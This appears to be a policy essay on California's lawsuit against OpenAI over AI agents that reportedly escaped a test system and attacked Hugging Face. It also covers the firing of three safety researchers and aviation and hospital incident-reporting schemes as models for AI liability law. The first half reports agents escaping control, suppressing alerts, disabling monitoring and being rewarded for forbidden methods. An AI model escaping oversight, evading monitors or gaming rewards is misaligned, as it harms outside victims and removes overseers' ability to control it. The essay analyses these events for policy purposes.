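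California's complaint names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It relies on two legal theories, public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is an activity that endangers the community at large, such as a factory leaking poisonous fumes, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The unfair-competition law covers misleading claims and other unlawful or unfair business practices.

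The complaint says that AI companies are responsible for developing their models "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law". For OpenAI, this would have meant keeping models it knew to be dangerous in a secure test system and watching them closely. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested such models in a flawed system without proper oversight. This is much like a negligence argument, although the complaint doesn't rely on negligence law.

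Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The lawsuit therefore concerns harm, what OpenAI told the public, and whether it followed its own policy.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger and give up profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Compensation for Hugging Face isn't among these remedies.

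The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. The complaint also counts roughly 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, and treating each of those as a violation instead would make the total $88 million. Counting each time a misleading claim reached the public could make it far larger. A court order on how OpenAI may test its models could matter more than any of these sums.

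### OpenAI's findings as evidence

Much of California's case comes from OpenAI itself. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint cites not only the 80 losses of control but also a report from early October in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's figures of about 1,200 and 700 agents match those in the METR investigation.

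OpenAI's August account would help a plaintiff even more. OpenAI already had a system that monitored its models' reasoning, but hadn't turned it on for these tests. It estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is much of the proof a victim would need in a negligence suit. OpenAI could answer that it had improved the system with hindsight, so the version available in July might have missed the attack.

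OpenAI has also said it may have made the problem worse during training. Some agents earned rewards after using forbidden methods to complete a task, which can teach a model to use such methods again.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

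The state describes that engagement very differently. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have been candid with the public about one attack while withholding information about others.

### Will the next developer test more or write less?

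A cautious lawyer could conclude from this case that a developer should write less down. OpenAI published its October findings voluntarily, and within six weeks they appeared as allegations in a lawsuit. OpenAI could tell the attorney general's office how many losses of control it had experienced only because it had counted them, and that number became one of the most damaging lines in the complaint.

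The lawyer might also recommend fewer tests, because in this case the test led to the harm. The complaint objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it trains models and experiments with them. But testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A developer worried about lawsuits could test its models only in that form. The results would describe the product fairly, but they would make the model look safer than it is if the developer presented them as a measure of what someone who stole it could do with it.

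The lawsuit can also be read the opposite way, as punishing OpenAI for looking too little. California complains that OpenAI didn't monitor its agents properly, missed or ignored the signs that they had escaped, and hid the extent of the problem. Running fewer tests would answer only the first complaint, and only for the tests OpenAI dropped. Keeping quiet wouldn't have helped much either, because Hugging Face had discovered and announced the intrusion. A thorough investigation in May, however, might have prevented the attack.

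Which reading is right depends partly on how easily victims can win without the developer's records. Suppose that thorough investigation, with everything written down, cuts the chance of an accident from r to r′ but raises the chance that the developer has to pay for one from q to q′. If the damages are the same either way, and the investigation itself costs little, keeping the records pays only if

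r′ / r < q / q′

If records would raise a developer's chance of paying for an accident from 80% to 90%, they are worth keeping if they prevent more than about 11% of accidents. If they would raise it from 10% to 50%, they have to prevent more than 80%. An attack on a company with its own security team is probably closer to the first case. Developers have the most to gain from keeping poor records in cases closer to the second, such as a theft from someone who never learns that AI was involved.

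There is little sign so far that OpenAI stopped looking for problems. It kept publishing unfavorable findings in October and November, after several states had begun investigating. On October 22, METR announced on its *Updates* page that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new weaknesses. But all of this happened before California sued, and it isn't evidence about other developers, which can learn from OpenAI's experience without having had an attack to explain.

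### The dismissed researchers

A developer can also limit what outsiders learn by controlling what its employees tell them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month after METR published its report. The news came out on October 1, and the three published an open letter on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI publicly defended the firings the next day.

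OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, as Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

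In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time. They write that everyone at OpenAI is left "guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired. They worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly or work closely with outside experts.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody has published the messages. OpenAI could have a good reason to enforce confidentiality strictly, since METR's investigators saw unusually sensitive records, and a developer that can't control such information may stop sharing it with evaluators. But even if the dismissals were justified, the remaining employees will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing any secrets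 by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share.

The dismissals are also the only consequence in the table imposed on individuals. Two of the three people dismissed had helped investigate the attack. No law required OpenAI to dismiss them, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on whether the dismissals were fair.

### If a safe harbor had been in force

The two state liability shields proposed before the attack would probably have made little difference to California's lawsuit. The original SB 813 covered only claims for personal injury and property damage, while the state is suing over misleading statements and a danger to the public. Also, the main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so it might never have been certified. Illinois's SB 3444 covered only catastrophes, and this attack wasn't one.

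A broader shield that covered internal tests and lawsuits by the state could have blocked the case if OpenAI had passed an audit, but it's hard to say whether OpenAI would have passed. It was monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, and it had tested the isolated system from which the agents escaped. An auditor who examined those parts of the company could have been satisfied, while one who asked for a list of every test that ran without monitoring would have found the gap in monitoring.

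It is also unknown whether OpenAI would have been more candid with such a shield. It would not have had to worry that a plaintiff would use its published estimate that monitoring would have caught the attack. But it would also have had less to fear from the next attack, and so less reason to spend weeks investigating this one. These effects can't be separated using the August report, because OpenAI wrote it while facing angry customers, several state investigations and a possible lawsuit, and had its own reasons to regain control of its models.

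## Aviation incident reports and hospital disclosure: protecting those who report bad news

A developer would have earned the liability shields in SB 813 and SB 3444 by obtaining a certificate or publishing documents. A safe harbor can also reward someone for reporting a problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own honest mistakes have been able to avoid fines and suspensions. Some hospitals tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation, although doing so doesn't make them immune from lawsuits.

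### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

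The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union argued that the FAA couldn't both punish pilots and receive their reports. NASA, which does aviation research but can't fine anyone, took over collecting the reports, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

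Anyone can file a report, including controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. If the report describes a hazard, they can send a warning without names to someone who can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter, and destroys the original report. A small share of the reports go into a public database without identifying details.

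The pilot keeps the stamped slip as proof of having reported. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. But it may learn of the same mistake in another way, for example from radar. It can then still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if the pilot

- broke the rule inadvertently
- reported within 10 days of when they knew, or should have known, about the violation
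- has no other violation on record from the previous five years
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence.

A pilot can therefore avoid a suspension by reporting an accidental drift from the assigned altitude, but not by reporting a deliberate flight under a bridge. NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents. It sends the crime reports to the Justice Department, the accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and both to the FAA.

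### What the reports can show

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976 and has sent more than 8,150 warnings. About 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, according to AOPA, which means many people report even when they have no penalty to avoid. In one case, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, and the mirrors were eventually turned so they no longer reflected sunlight into the sky.

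The reports are good for spotting hazards like this, but not for measuring how safe flying is. NASA doesn't verify them, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far a plane dropped in turbulence. Many people who see a problem never report it. Reports also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights rather than because each flight became safer. Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented.

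Reporting a hazard doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that ASRS and five other reporting systems had together received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport (Price 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but didn't analyze it sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. NASA, which runs ASRS, can warn the FAA but can't order it to move a helicopter route.

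### Michigan's hospitals admit their errors

Hospitals traditionally responded to a malpractice claim by handing it to a lawyer and telling the patient as little as possible. The University of Michigan Health System changed its approach in July 2001. When it learns that a patient may have suffered a preventable injury, risk managers with clinical experience investigate. If they find an error, the hospital admits it and offers compensation. If they don't, it explains their conclusion and defends itself in court if necessary.

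*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the disclosure program began.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
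| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. But the study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, perhaps because the state had limited malpractice damages in 1994. The health system also employs nearly all its doctors and insures itself through its own company, so it could admit fault and pay without persuading anyone else. A hospital whose doctors each have their own insurer would find this harder.

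Paid claims may have fallen because the hospital injured fewer people, because more patients were satisfied with an explanation, or because the hospital failed to disclose some errors. The study couldn't rule out the last possibility.

The most relevant result for AI is that staff kept reporting problems even though the hospital might now tell patients about them. Incidents reported to the risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. But reports had already risen from 360 in 1998, so the program may not explain all of the increase.

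### Later studies of disclosure

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test, because it compares four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with comparable hospitals that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four hospitals, and liability trends didn't get worse at any of them. Disclosure therefore seems affordable, but Michigan's large savings may not be typical.

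Most investigations also end without a payment. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues found in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems* that 91% of the events such a program handled in 2013–15 didn't qualify for compensation. The median payment for the rest was $75,000, and only 5% of all events led to a claim or lawsuit.

Results were more dramatic at a hospital system in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where new claims per 1,000 admissions fell by about two-thirds in the first seven years of its program, according to the Armstrong Institute's *A New Focus — and Journal — at the Intersection of Patient Safety* (2018).

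An apology without an investigation or an offer doesn't have the same effect. Many states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, partly in the hope of reducing lawsuits. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a 2019 *Stanford Law Review* article which found that these laws led to more lawsuits against doctors who aren't surgeons, and to higher average payments. Its explanation is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they didn't know about. This suggests that a victim can benefit from a disclosure even if no jury hears it.

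Lesaca also cites a 2026 review which found that full disclosure programs either reduced lawsuits and costs or left them unchanged. The review found little evidence about whether the programs made care safer.

### Safety reports that victims can't use

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a federal law, a hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for common causes. These documents are privileged, so a patient generally can't obtain them or use them in a lawsuit. The privilege has a few narrow exceptions, including one for some criminal cases. It doesn't cover medical records or other information that the hospital keeps separately, so a patient can still sue using those records and the testimony of witnesses.

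Patients' lawyers complain that the privilege keeps some of the best evidence from them. A medical record might show that a nurse gave ten times the right dose, but not that the hospital had analyzed three identical mistakes the year before. Hospitals also have a reason to put as many documents as possible into the protected system. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

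A case under a separate Tennessee law shows how hard it is to protect disclosures without hiding the truth. A man died after being discharged from an emergency room, and hospital representatives told his widow what their internal review had concluded. The hospital later argued that she couldn't use what they had said. In 2025, the Tennessee Supreme Court ruled that the hospital had given up its privilege over those statements by making them, but that the review's files were still privileged. Baker Donelson's *"Open Discussion" of an "Adverse Patient Incident"* explains that the court worried that hospitals would share the favorable parts of an investigation and hide the rest.

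In 2026, Tennessee's legislature changed the law so that nobody can use the conversation as evidence if a patient or relative first signs an acknowledgment that it is confidential. Hospitals can now speak more freely, but a widow in the same position could not repeat in court what the hospital told her and would have to prove it some other way.

### Three kinds of protection

These examples show that a law can protect someone who reports a problem from three different things.

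| Protection from | Example | Can the victim still sue? | Can the victim use the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and suspensions | Pilots who report to NASA | Yes | The waiver doesn't prevent it, but NASA destroys the original |
| Use of the report as evidence | Hospitals that report to a patient safety organization | Yes | No |
| Liability for the harm | SB 3444, as proposed | Only if the developer was at least reckless | Only in such a case |

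A legislature can offer the first two protections and still let victims recover their losses. The second would remove one reason for a developer to avoid investigating, because victims couldn't use the findings against it in court. An inexpensive investigation would then be worthwhile if it prevented any accidents at all.

But the privilege can make it too hard for victims to win. If they win only 10% of cases without the developer's records, the developer has little reason to spend much on safety. A better law would protect only the analysis a developer writes for its report, and would require the developer to keep the original logs and test results and give them to victims who sue. Victims might then win half their cases whether or not the developer had investigated. The developer would have a strong reason to prevent accidents, and its analysis wouldn't hurt it in court.

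### How frontier AI laws treat incident reports

California's SB 53 does little to keep a developer's incident reports from being used against it in fines or lawsuits. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the office may share them with the governor, the legislature, federal officials and other state agencies. Because SB 53 doesn't make the reports privileged, the attorney general could use one to seek a fine, and a victim's lawyers could demand the developer's copy.

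The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can also fine them. Pilots rejected this arrangement in 1975. AI developers can't refuse to take part, as the pilots did, because reporting is compulsory. But they are usually the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, and they can't report incidents they don't notice.

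Experience with hospitals also suggests that a legal duty to report has limits. The United Kingdom and the Australian state of Victoria require hospitals to tell patients about serious errors. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, report that Victoria's law made disclosure more reliable but its rigid requirements didn't suit complicated cases. They warn that mandates can lead hospitals to treat disclosure as a formality.

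The incidents reported under SB 53 are also very different from those reported to ASRS. NASA asks for reports of near misses and sends accident reports elsewhere, while three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 count only if they cause harm. An AI agent that escapes from a test without doing damage is much like an airliner that narrowly misses a mountain, and other developers would benefit from hearing about the escape.

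The best arrangement would probably keep compulsory reports for serious incidents and add a protected channel for near misses. Aviation has both, since reporting to NASA doesn't replace any report the law requires. For AI, near-miss reports could go to a body that can't fine developers, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards.

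Anonymity would be much harder to preserve for AI developers, though. An anonymous report about a missed altitude could be about any of thousands of flight crews, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of a frontier model. Readers might guess which company was involved, so AI reports would need firm legal limits on how the government could use them.

NASA told federal officials that reports to ASRS come from individuals, not businesses. Waiving a company's fine does not protect an engineer who fears being fired, as OpenAI's dispute with three of its researchers illustrates. Employees and contractors should therefore be able to use the protected channel without their employer's permission, and the law should bar retaliation against them.

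### Keeping confession from becoming a cheap shield

Suppose the developer in the worked example discovers after release that its model is dangerous. If reporting the danger gave it immunity from lawsuits, it could file a report, skip the $0.6 billion fix and leave the public with $5 billion of expected harm. Protection for reporting must therefore not cover liability for the harm itself.

Waiving only the fine is much safer, because a developer that could pay $50 billion in damages would still fix the problem. A developer with $5 billion in assets might not, since it would expect to lose only $0.5 billion in court. The waiver should therefore also depend on fixing the problem, as it already does in a separate FAA program for companies. An airline that inadvertently breaks a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and adopts a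 lasting solution that the FAA accepts.

The fine has to be large enough for a developer to want the waiver. If the state had a 25% chance of discovering a hidden danger before an accident, a fine of about $450 million would persuade even the developer with $5 billion in assets to report the danger and fix it. Waiving SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. A waiver matters more to a pilot, who could otherwise lose several months' work to a suspension.

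A developer should also lose the protection if it knew about the danger when it released the model, or if its report left out important results. The reporting period should start when the developer knew or should have known about the problem, as it does for pilots, so that a developer can't gain time by not looking. In OpenAI's case, a regulator could have argued that the period started in late May, when staff first noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.

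The pilots' rule about earlier violations would need to change, however. A pilot may go five years without breaking a rule, but a company running thousands of agents will probably have several incidents a year. A single finding of a violation would remove its reason to report the others. A better rule would deny the waiver only when a developer repeats a problem it had already promised to fix.
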